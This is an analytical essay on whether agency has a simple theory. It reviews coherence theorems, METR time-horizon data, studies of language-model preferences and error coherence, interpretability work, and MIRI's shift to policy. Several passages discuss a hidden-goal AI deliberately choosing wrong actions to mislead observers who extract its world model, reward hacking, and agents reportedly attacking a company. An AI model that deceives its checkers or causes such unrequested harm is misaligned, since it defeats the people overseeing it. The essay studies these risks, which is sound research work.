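$H$ is the hypothesis, $\mu$ is one of the distributions in it, and $U$ is the agent's utility.

Suppose a sensor reports a 0 or a 1 each day. On even days it repeats the previous day's digit, and on odd days the digit comes from a process far too complicated for the agent to describe. Every complete hypothesis that an ordinary Bayesian agent can hold is wrong about the odd days, and those errors may lead it to discard a hypothesis that is right about the even days. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold the hypothesis that even days repeat the previous day's digit and that the digit on odd days could be either one. Offered a bet that wins $2 on a 1 and loses $1 on a 0, it accepts on even days that follow a 1 and refuses on odd days, because the worst case is then a loss.

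If nine out of ten odd-day digits were actually 1s, this caution would cost the agent an average of $1.70 each time it refused. But the agent can hold many partial hypotheses, including one about how often 1s appear on odd days, and learn which of them fit. In suitable environments, where early mistakes can be undone, it eventually does about as well as any true hypothesis on its list guarantees, even if that hypothesis leaves most of the world undescribed.

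Updating on evidence is harder than in the ordinary theory. The worst case for an agent's whole plan may differ from the worst case for the rest of it, so an agent that forgot the possibilities that didn't happen might abandon a good plan halfway through. Kosoy and Appel's agent therefore keeps track of how well it would have done in those possibilities. Their approach is evidence that a compact theory can cover agents much smaller than their world. But it is a theory of how to reason, and doesn't by itself give grounds to expect training to produce agents that reason that way.

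### What stays open about goals

To predict an agent's behaviour, people need to know both its beliefs and its goal. If they see a drone fly across the bay, they can't tell whether it expects no storm or gives little weight to being lost in one. Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a world model, so observers can't infer both from behaviour alone. The DeepMind theorems avoid this difficulty by assuming that the observer already knows the goal.

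In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that maximises a fixed score for outcomes, where the score only approximates what its designer wants. They compare an untrained robot that knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes with a superintelligent robot that maximises a random score. The first will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless, while the second would rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two outcomes.

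The paper claims that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its designer conveys an impractically large amount of information, measured in bits, about what they want. One answer about which of two clips is better conveys at most one bit, so the 5,500 comparisons used to train each Atari agent conveyed at most 5,500 bits. The paper also claims that limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

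Marklund and colleagues say that this applies to any objective that current AI development produces. But they define their agent as one that maximises its score, and a trained system might not do that. Their result makes it more worrying if trained systems turn out to maximise fixed objectives about outcomes, but it gives no reason to think that they will.

| Result | What it constrains | Main condition |
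|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Choices between gambles | The agent already satisfies all four axioms |
| Richens and Everitt | Beliefs about causes | It does well after any change to the environment |
| Richens and colleagues | Beliefs about what actions lead to | It pursues long goals well in a finite world |
| Cifuentes | The same beliefs, with random choices or hidden states | Its goals refer to the real states of the world |
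| Nayebi | Beliefs and memory | It does well on average on a given set of bets |
| Infra-Bayesianism | How to form beliefs and choose | One of its partial hypotheses is true |
| Marklund and colleagues | The results of pursuing a flawed goal | It is very capable and maximises a fixed score |

Of the results in this section, those about beliefs best support the claim that a simple theory of agency exists. They apply to agents of any design, and they reach specific conclusions by assuming little more than competence. But such a theory should let people derive much of an agent's behaviour, and these theorems establish only what the agent must know. Deriving its behaviour also requires knowing its goals, and none of the theorems determines which goals a competent agent will have. The coherence arguments come closest because they concern preferences in general, but an agent with almost any goals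 can satisfy their axioms.

The application claim has some support, but it is weaker. The conditions concern performance, which is an advantage because engineers can test performance without understanding how a system works. Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract a world model from a capable AI and use it to check the AI's plans, but they leave developing methods that work at a useful scale to future research.

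The extraction also relies on the agent competently pursuing whatever goal someone gives it, a limitation that better algorithms wouldn't remove. A system with a hidden goal, the kind people would most want to check, might deliberately choose the wrong action, and the observer would then calculate a false model of the world from its choices. The guarantee is therefore least dependable for such systems.

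## What trained systems show about agency, 2020–2026

No theorem determines which goals a competent agent will have, so people who want to know what drives a trained system have to study that system. They have had more to study each year since 2020, as AI companies working without a theory of agency have built language models that can handle longer and longer tasks.

### Long tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks this progress with a measure called the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an AI system's chance of success from that time. If $t$ is the expert's time, the curve has roughly the form

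$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, $h$, is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. With $\beta = 1$, a system with a four-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 25% of twelve-hour tasks. These are the expert's hours, and the AI system may need far less time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR has since put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

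METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and only 31 of the 228 tasks take an expert eight hours or more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for uncertainty in the experts' times could lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, and doesn't rule out 60%. But even a 60% cut would leave GPT-5 with a horizon of about 86 minutes, 24 times GPT-4's.

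*How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks are public, so a company could easily inflate its score, even unintentionally. A commenter replied that the trend had lasted six years and that other sets of tasks show it too. Most of METR's tasks involve software or research, though, and the same method gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks.

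MIRI strongly expected engineers to need a full theory of logical uncertainty, but so far they have managed without one. This is hardly evidence about whether agency has a simple theory, because training can produce an ability without anyone understanding it, whether or not the ability has a short explanation.

A long horizon also doesn't show that a system has its own goals, since a person sets each task. But according to OpenAI, its agents probably attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, so these systems can already do harm that nobody asked for when they pursue goals.

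### The 2010 forecasts

In 2010, Salamon and colleagues made six forecasts on the assumption that intelligence follows simple principles. One was that human-level AI would come from a conceptual breakthrough rather than from more hardware. But much of the progress so far has come from scale. It is also hard to say when AI reaches human level, because its abilities are so uneven. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) write that AI is likely to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman abilities in others.

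A language model's loss falls predictably as engineers add weights, text and computing power. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) explains that the loss of a network with $N$ weights is roughly proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, ten times as many weights would cut the loss by about 21%, and a thousand times as many would halve it. More recently, companies have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer and do better when they can think for longer. The transformer, the network design behind these models, is arguably a breakthrough, but it isn't a theory of intelligence like the physical theories John McCarthy had in mind, so this forecast looks wrong so far.

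The forecast that human-level AI would arrive without much warning also looks wrong, because people who followed the trend in AI time horizons have had years of notice. According to *METR Time Horizons*, these horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since.

It is too early to judge the forecasts that superhuman AIs would have a large advantage in designing AI algorithms and that machine intelligence might then grow suddenly. Growth has sped up but stayed fairly smooth, and the analysis that gives the tenfold figure predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

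The forecast that brain-inspired AI would come before a software copy of a whole brain applied only if progress came through neuroscience. Nobody has copied a human brain, and engineers built language models without working out how brains think, so the forecast remains untested.

Nobody has yet built the transparent, demonstrably safe AI that Salamon and colleagues thought might be possible. They forecast only that people might manage to build it, so they could still be right.

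"How Intelligible Is Intelligence?" made better predictions for the case where intelligence doesn't follow from simple principles than for the case where it does. AI did develop gradually, and it did produce black boxes whose behaviour engineers can't prove in advance. But the paper also predicted that engineers in this case would copy the brain's heuristics rather than repeat evolution's search, and companies instead paid for an enormous search of their own, using gradient descent. They also didn't have to invent a separate trick for each skill, since much the same method produced systems that can translate, write essays and program.

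### A short recipe and what it produces

The forecasts went wrong partly because forecasters did not distinguish between a simple method for making an intelligent system and a simple finished system. A programmer can write the core of a training program in a few hundred lines, but the resulting network may have a trillion weights, and nobody knows a short description of what they do.

The weights follow from the training program, the text and the random numbers at the start. If $K(w)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the weights $w$, then

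$$K(w) \le \ell(\text{training program}) + \ell(\text{text}) + \ell(\text{random numbers}) + c,$$

where $\ell$ is length and $c$ is a small constant. If the training program takes up one megabyte and the text ten terabytes, the text makes up almost all of the total. A short training program therefore puts almost no limit on how complicated the network can be.

This description also would not help someone predict what the network will do, because the only obvious way to use it is to train the network and run it. In 2010, Salamon and colleagues raised the similar possibility that the fastest known way to predict some physical processes is to run them.

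A network could still have a simple core. If engineers train one on sums, it might learn the rule for carrying digits, or it might store a table of answers. Either would reduce the loss on the training sums, and a large network could combine them, using a rule for most cases and a list of exceptions.

Scaling is therefore good evidence that learning follows simple principles. If each skill needed its own method, we wouldn't expect a single recipe to work for so many of them, or losses to fall along a smooth curve. But scaling doesn't show whether the resulting agent is simple. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* compares today's AI to alchemy, and alchemists also had recipes that worked for reasons they didn't know.

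### Ranking five hundred outcomes

If trained systems were simple agents of the kind economists describe, their choices would fit a single utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", showed the models two at a time, and asked which state of the world they would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

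They then looked for the utilities that best explained the choices. In their model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and the chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first 84% of the time.

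The fit improved with scale. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with 25% for an agent that chose between each pair by coin toss. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their prizes, as the expected-utility rule requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

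Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model with such a preference may deny it when asked directly.

One of their results fits the ideal agent badly. They offered models $1,000 immediately or a different amount after a delay of up to five years. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a delay of $n$ months divides the value of money by $1 + kn$, and this curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. An agent that discounts in this way will change its mind just because time has passed. If $k$ is 0.1, it prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, but it prefers $1,080 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve. A year later it would want to reverse the second choice. People tend to discount hyperbolically too, so larger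 models may simply be better at learning how people choose.

Part of the trend may also come from a bias toward the first option listed, which weakens as models get larger. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, always chose the first option. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B showed less of this bias, and GPT-4o showed hardly any. A model that always chose the first option would look indifferent between every pair of outcomes once its answers from both orders were combined.

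Someone who thinks competent agents converge on maximising expected utility should expect preferences to become more coherent with scale. But that result favours a simple theory only slightly, because a model that predicts human writing better should also answer related questions more consistently, even if no simple theory is true.

### Several rankings at once

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used a stricter test. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes by how funny they are, people by who should die in a self-driving-car dilemma, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. Each category had 50 items, and every model compared every pair in both orders and in four wordings.

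Suppose a model chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. If its choices came from one ranking plus independent random noise, it would choose A over C at least 90% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, its choices contain no cycle that a test like that of Mazeika and colleagues would count, but they fall 30 percentage points below that minimum. Chawla and colleagues measured the average shortfall and compared it with what noise alone would produce. They could reject a single noisy ranking in nearly all cases, and keeping the wording and order fixed didn't remove the inconsistency. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

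A committee can behave like this even if each member is consistent. If three voters rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of several rankings, and it often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. They also calculated an effective number of rankings, which is 2 if two rankings are equally common and about 1.4 if one of the two supplies 90% of the answers. For the moral dilemmas, this number was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.6 for human respondents and 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma 4 31B also needed only one ranking for each of the factual topics, but about three for jokes.

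They suggest that the rankings may reflect distinct systems of values, since language models learn from millions of authors who disagree. This explanation is less convincing for the factual topics. OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations yielded 4.9 rankings, and it is hard to see how differences in values would produce several rankings of cities by population. Patchy knowledge could produce some of the same inconsistency. The method also became less reliable in tests on artificial data once there were five rankings to find.

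*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) examined six models' numerical judgements of a person's preferences, such as how much someone would pay for an item. In examples with flights, flats and hotels, no single utility function could reproduce the answers well. This inconsistency matters to companies that use such judgements to shop for someone, but it shows less about what the models themselves prefer.

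The evidence for several rankings counts against treating these models as single utility maximisers. It counts less against Ngo's proposal that every agent is a coalition of smaller ones, since that proposal would lead us to expect something like this. But it doesn't yet predict how many rankings there should be, or explain why Gemma 4 31B needs three for jokes and one for everything else.

### Preferences that don't motivate

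A model's ranking of outcomes is much more worrying if the model acts on it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. The researchers first gave the models forced choices about four topics, including countries and political policies, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers on each topic. On average, these functions correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

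The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese text into English. The instructions described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking in one version and near the bottom in the other. Three other language models, which were not shown the promise of funding, judged which piece was better.

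Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is within sampling error of chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models had room to improve, since telling them directly how important it was to do well raised quality in 25 of the 28 combinations, and work done with this instruction won 76.8% of the time.

When Zhou and Ackerman offered to fund something harmful, the models' work got worse and won only 40.5% of the time against work with no funding attached. The models therefore responded to what the money was for, at least when it was for something their training had probably taught them to avoid. This is evidence against the possibility that they didn't treat the sponsor's promise as real.

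An agent that maximised the utilities it reports should put more effort into getting what it ranks highest, so the result is evidence against describing these models as such agents. Someone could answer that the reported rankings aren't the models' real utilities, but then the 94.4% accuracy is no longer evidence that the models have coherent goals. A model's rankings might also guide what it chooses to do without affecting how well it does a task that someone else has chosen.

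### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An AI system can fail because it steadily pursues the wrong result, or because it does something different each time. Hägele and colleagues measured how much of a model's error is of each kind by asking it the same question at least 30 times. They used a standard formula from statistics,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose the right answer to a sum is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. If a model outputs 11 and 15 equally often, its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 4, so its error-incoherence is 4/13, or 31%.

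The researchers tested several models from 2025 on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models' errors were less consistent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. The same was true when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, though the two groups were about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions probably doesn't fully explain the pattern.

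Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learnt where to go sooner than they learnt to head there consistently.

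Averaging several independent answers reduces variance but not bias. In the example with a variance of 4, averaging four answers would reduce the variance to 1 and the error-incoherence to 10%. An AI system that acts in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one and try again.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), objected that their measure captures only the proportions of random and systematic error. A nearly perfect model would count as highly incoherent if its few errors were random, and a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would count as coherent. He also thought larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments.

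In the comments on RobertM's post, members of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. They still defended the main result, saying that the link between longer tasks and less consistent errors is extremely robust. They also said they trusted measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't determine the paper's conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about length but argues that inconsistent errors have at least three different causes, each of which needs its own remedy.

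RobertM seems right that these experiments provide little evidence about a system with a hidden goal, because such a system might answer science questions well and misbehave only when it had something to gain. The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues say that bias could dominate where the training objective itself is wrong.

The finding about length is expected whether or not agency is simple, because small random errors build up in any long process that doesn't correct them. Even an ideal agent would make errors if it had limited time to think. Still, the result makes it less useful to predict a current model's mistakes by asking what goal they serve.

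### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of one model, GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers asked it to reach a goal square in grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with varying numbers of walls. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The researchers could calculate the best moves and compare them with the model's.

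The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Another grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67% of the time and succeeded in 71% of attempts, compared with 76% in the same grid without the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learnt to associate keys with progress in games. An agent pursuing only the goal square would ignore a useless key unless it was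 on the way.

To look for the model's beliefs, the researchers trained a small network to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. This decoder was right about 70% of the time and usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions. About 58% of the model's mistakes on the real grid would have been correct moves on the decoded one, so some of them may have come from false beliefs rather than a lack of purpose. But this figure needs to be compared with chance, because two of the four possible moves are correct whenever the goal is in a different row and column from the agent with no walls between them. Averaged over grid sizes, 83% of the model's moves were correct on the decoded grid and 87% on the real one, so the decoded beliefs predicted its behaviour slightly less well than the real grid did.

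The model's internal activity also contained traces of a plan. Just before the model answered, a decoder could identify its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. The best result for the next five moves together was 7%, which is low but far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

A decoder can find information that the model never uses. Arghal and colleagues therefore altered the model's internal activity to represent the agent or the goal in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they altered every layer at once, either at the part of the text that describes the grid or just before the answer. Altering a single layer at the positions where the decoder had read the map had no effect.

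These experiments give the application claim some support, since describing the model as having a goal and a rough map explains much of what it did. The theorems on competent agents also lead people to expect a capable navigator to have this kind of information. The useless key's effect is harder to explain so compactly, because predicting it requires knowing what the model learnt from games. One small model in a toy world can't show how common such exceptions are.

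### A workspace inside the model

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, can look more directly for compact structure. In July 2026, a team at Anthropic reported a candidate in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and others. The title refers to a theory of the human brain. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that people don't notice most of their brain activity, such as the activity that adjusts their posture, but can describe and deliberately use some of it, such as a plan to go shopping. According to the theory, a shared workspace makes this small part available for many purposes.

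According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. They measured how much each piece of internal activity affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. In mathematical terms this is an average Jacobian,

$$\bar{J} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\right],$$

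where $h$ is the activity at some point in the network and $y$ is the later output. If a small change in one direction makes the model more likely to mention Paris in most contexts, for example, that direction is a sign that the model is ready to talk about Paris.

MindBlog reports that the resulting set of representations has all five properties the researchers looked for in a workspace. The set accounts for only a few per cent of the variation in the model's internal activity, according to a summary by the company Apolo. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the brain theory, discussed the work with one of the researchers while it was in progress. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say the report changed partly in response to their questions. This outside scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent replication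 of the experiments.

If the result holds up, it is the best sign so far that a trained network has some compact organisation that nobody designed. A shared workspace is more likely if capable minds tend to have a common structure, so the result slightly favours a simple theory. However, a language model may need a common store of things to say simply because it learns from text. Even if a workspace exists, researchers would still have to read its contents, case by case, to learn which goals a system will pursue.

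### How the findings bear on a simple theory

These findings are mainly about the application claim. For each finding, the table shows whether it was more likely if a simple theory of agency describes trained systems, more likely if it doesn't, or about equally likely either way.

| Finding | When to expect it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Systems handle long tasks, though nobody has a theory of agency | Either way | Training can produce abilities that nobody understands |
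| Progress was gradual and came largely from scale | Slightly more if not simple | The 2010 forecasts linked simplicity to a breakthrough, but confused the recipe with the result |
| One training recipe works for many skills | Either way | It supports simple principles of learning, and the trained agent may still be complicated |
| Nobody has a short description of a trained network | More if not simple | It may also mean that researchers haven't found one yet |
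| Larger models' choices fit a utility function better | Slightly more if simple | Better imitation of people could have the same effect |
| Choices often fit several rankings better than one | More if not simple | A theory of coalitions could allow for it |
| Models don't work harder for outcomes they rank highly | More if not simple | A utility maximiser should |
| Errors become less consistent as reasoning gets longer | Either way | Random errors build up in any long process |
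| A model in a maze acts on a rough map and a goal | Slightly more if simple | Theorems on competent agents point the same way |
| A useless key distracts the same model | More if not simple | The explanation depends on details of what it learnt |
| A small shared workspace inside a model | Slightly more if simple | Learning from text might be enough to produce it |

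## Dividing effort between theory and experiment, 2021–2026

Evidence from trained systems bears mostly on the application claim. MIRI, however, gave up most of its theoretical research because of the timing claim. Its leaders still thought people could understand intelligence, but they didn't expect anyone to do so before AI became too powerful to correct.

### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020, when it gave up on the programme it had started in 2017. It kept its agent foundations team but didn't try to enlarge it. In 2023 it made policy and communications its top priorities. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understood such systems far better.

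MIRI explained the change in a January 2024 strategy update. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that dangerous AI would need few or no new algorithms. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than expected. MIRI therefore had less hope of a technical solution in time and more hope of persuading governments to act. It still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

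Some people disagreed. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI thought research was what the institute did best in the longer term, and suggested using its experience with agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards. One reader of the update pointed out that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the alignment problem, many of them with similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the supposed medium for light, before Einstein showed in 1905 that they didn't need it. The reader thought a breakthrough in alignment could come just as suddenly, perhaps within ten years. Einstein is a hand-picked example, since fields where no breakthrough came are mostly forgotten, but he does show that slow progress so far is weak evidence about the next decade.

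The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Senior managers considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided to part ways. Lack of money doesn't seem to have forced the decision, since MIRI (2024) expected to finish the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

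A commenter objected that a halt to AI development is useful only if somebody uses the extra time, so MIRI had every reason to keep sponsoring the team. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and that he was glad the team's work existed, but that MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in that work to keep paying for it. The reply suggests that their doubts weren't only about when AGI would arrive. Soares and Yudkowsky also believed that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to make some people smarter. Their reasons for giving up the work didn't include a belief that there was no theory to find.

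### Four reasons to think intelligence is understandable

In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares give four reasons to think people can in principle understand intelligence.

Scientists have a poor record of identifying things that nobody will ever understand. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were returning to the idea of a "vital principle" in living things, beyond physics and chemistry. Biochemists later showed that he was wrong by working out many separate mechanisms. Their success is a good reason to expect people to understand intelligence eventually, but a much weaker reason to expect the explanation to be short.

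Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the variety of things people can do. A bee's brain suits life in a hive and can't design a dam. People built nuclear reactors with the same kind of brain that their ancestors used to make handaxes. This is good evidence of a general ability, but the pattern behind it could lie in how brains learn. What they learn could still be complicated, as it is in large neural networks.

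Another reason is that some people with amnesia tell the same joke in exactly the same words again and again, which suggests that their brains repeat a stable calculation that scientists could one day describe. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the description they hope for to a mechanic's account of a car's gears. The mechanic can predict how the gears will turn without following every atom, and knows when the prediction will fail, for example when the teeth wear down. The repeated joke shows that a person's mind has some structure above the level of single neurons, but not that very different agents share that structure, as a simple theory of agency would require.

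People who believe that a simple theory of agency exists find the progress already made the most persuasive reason. Solomonoff's weights, for example, define exactly what it means for one hypothesis to be simpler than another. Programmers also understand every principle behind the chess computer Deep Blue, because they wrote its code by hand. These are the best examples in support of the belief, though nobody can run Solomonoff's method and Deep Blue could only play chess.

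The supplement's short answer to the question *Is intelligence understandable in principle?* is "Probably". It mentions that researchers have worked out how one small network adds numbers and why some models rank 9.11 above 9.9 (they treat the numbers as dates). But nobody can yet explain exactly why a language model chooses a particular chess move.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that whether people could have understood superintelligence matters mainly for deciding what to do after a halt to the AI race. Their argument that superintelligence would kill everyone doesn't depend on the answer. If they are right that no research will succeed in time without a halt, it makes sense to leave the question until later. Someone who thinks current research has a fair chance of succeeding can't postpone the question, because theorists and experimenters are already competing for the same money and people.

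### Who works on theory now

After the agent foundations team left MIRI, Scott Garrabrant and others planned to continue as independent researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote in August that he had been out of work for a little over a month. He had no grant yet and had set up a page where people could fund his research directly. His main subject was still how one intelligence can trust another, including how an AI could preserve its safety when it modifies itself. He said that secrecy at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out, and that he thought research went considerably more slowly without outside criticism.

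Other theorists never worked in that team. John Wentworth and David Lorell study when two models that make the same predictions must also share concepts, meaning that people could translate one model's hidden variables into the other's. If such models must share concepts, people have a better chance of reading an AI's beliefs. In September 2026 Levine published a survey to invite working mathematicians to join in. Its open problems require no previous knowledge of AI safety.

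Public funding for alignment research has also grown. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched a fund with other governments, companies and charities. The institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). The money went to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of £450,000 each. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports that the fund received more than 800 applications and that the chosen projects include work in mathematics and learning theory.

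MIRI spent at most $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, less than a third of this one round. But the fund covers every kind of alignment research, and only part of it pays for theory. Much of that theory concerns learning or economics and has little to do with ideal agents. Before 2020, a single funder's opinion of MIRI, such as Open Philanthropy's, could largely determine how much agent foundations research took place. Theorists can now apply to more funders, though they compete with hundreds of other proposals.

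### Covering more than one possibility

A fund that supports 60 projects is following advice that Krakovna gave nine years earlier in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017). Nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, so she wanted teams to start from different assumptions, which would make it more likely that at least some were right.

The most important assumption for her was how closely future AI will resemble present systems. If they are similar, safety problems will carry over, and researchers should test existing systems. Otherwise, researchers have more reason to derive safety from general principles or look for other designs. She noted that safety researchers in companies tended to expect more similarity than MIRI did. She also thought researchers might learn general lessons from experiments even if future systems are different.

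Krakovna found MIRI's research quite useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. She wanted more work on scenarios where future systems are moderately similar to present ones, and on AI made of many separate parts, since MIRI assumed a single agent. The right balance between theory and experiment could also vary by problem. She thought research on side effects needed more theory, such as a formal definition of a side effect, while research on reward hacking had plenty of theory and needed more experiments.

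The similarity assumption has held up fairly well so far. Krakovna expected more advanced systems to exploit their rewards in cleverer ways, and researchers in 2026 are still trying to stop reward hacking. This is a reason to give experiments a larger share of research effort than someone would have chosen in 2017.

Krakovna's argument is a reason for nobody to put everything into one approach, but it can't determine how much each approach should get. If experiments and a second approach each have an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 36%. If the two always succeed or fail together, it remains 20%. Adding an independent approach with a 2% chance of success to the experiments raises the chance only from 20% to 21.6%, so a different approach adds little unless it has a reasonable chance of working. One success is enough only if the companies that build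 powerful AI use it.

### A model of the division

A small model can show how much each claim matters to the division of effort. Let $x$ be the share of effort that goes to theory, so that $1-x$ goes to experiments, and choose $x$ to make

$$V(x) = T \ln x + E \ln(1-x)$$

as large as possible. $E$ is the chance that empirical work succeeds. $T$ is the chance that theory pays off, which is the probability of the existence claim, times the probability of the application claim if a theory exists, times the probability of the timing claim if both of those are true.

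The logarithms represent diminishing returns. Going from one theorist to two adds as much as going from ten to twenty. A little extra effort therefore adds $T/x$ per unit if it goes to theory and $E/(1-x)$ if it goes to experiments. At the best division these are equal, since otherwise moving some effort would help, and so

$$x = \frac{T}{T+E}.$$

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the existence claim has a probability of 0.5, the application claim 0.4 and the timing claim 0.1. Then $T$ is 0.02. If $E$ is 0.2, theory should get 0.02/0.22, or about 9% of the effort.

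| Existence | Application | Timing | Chance that experiments succeed | Share for theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 29% |

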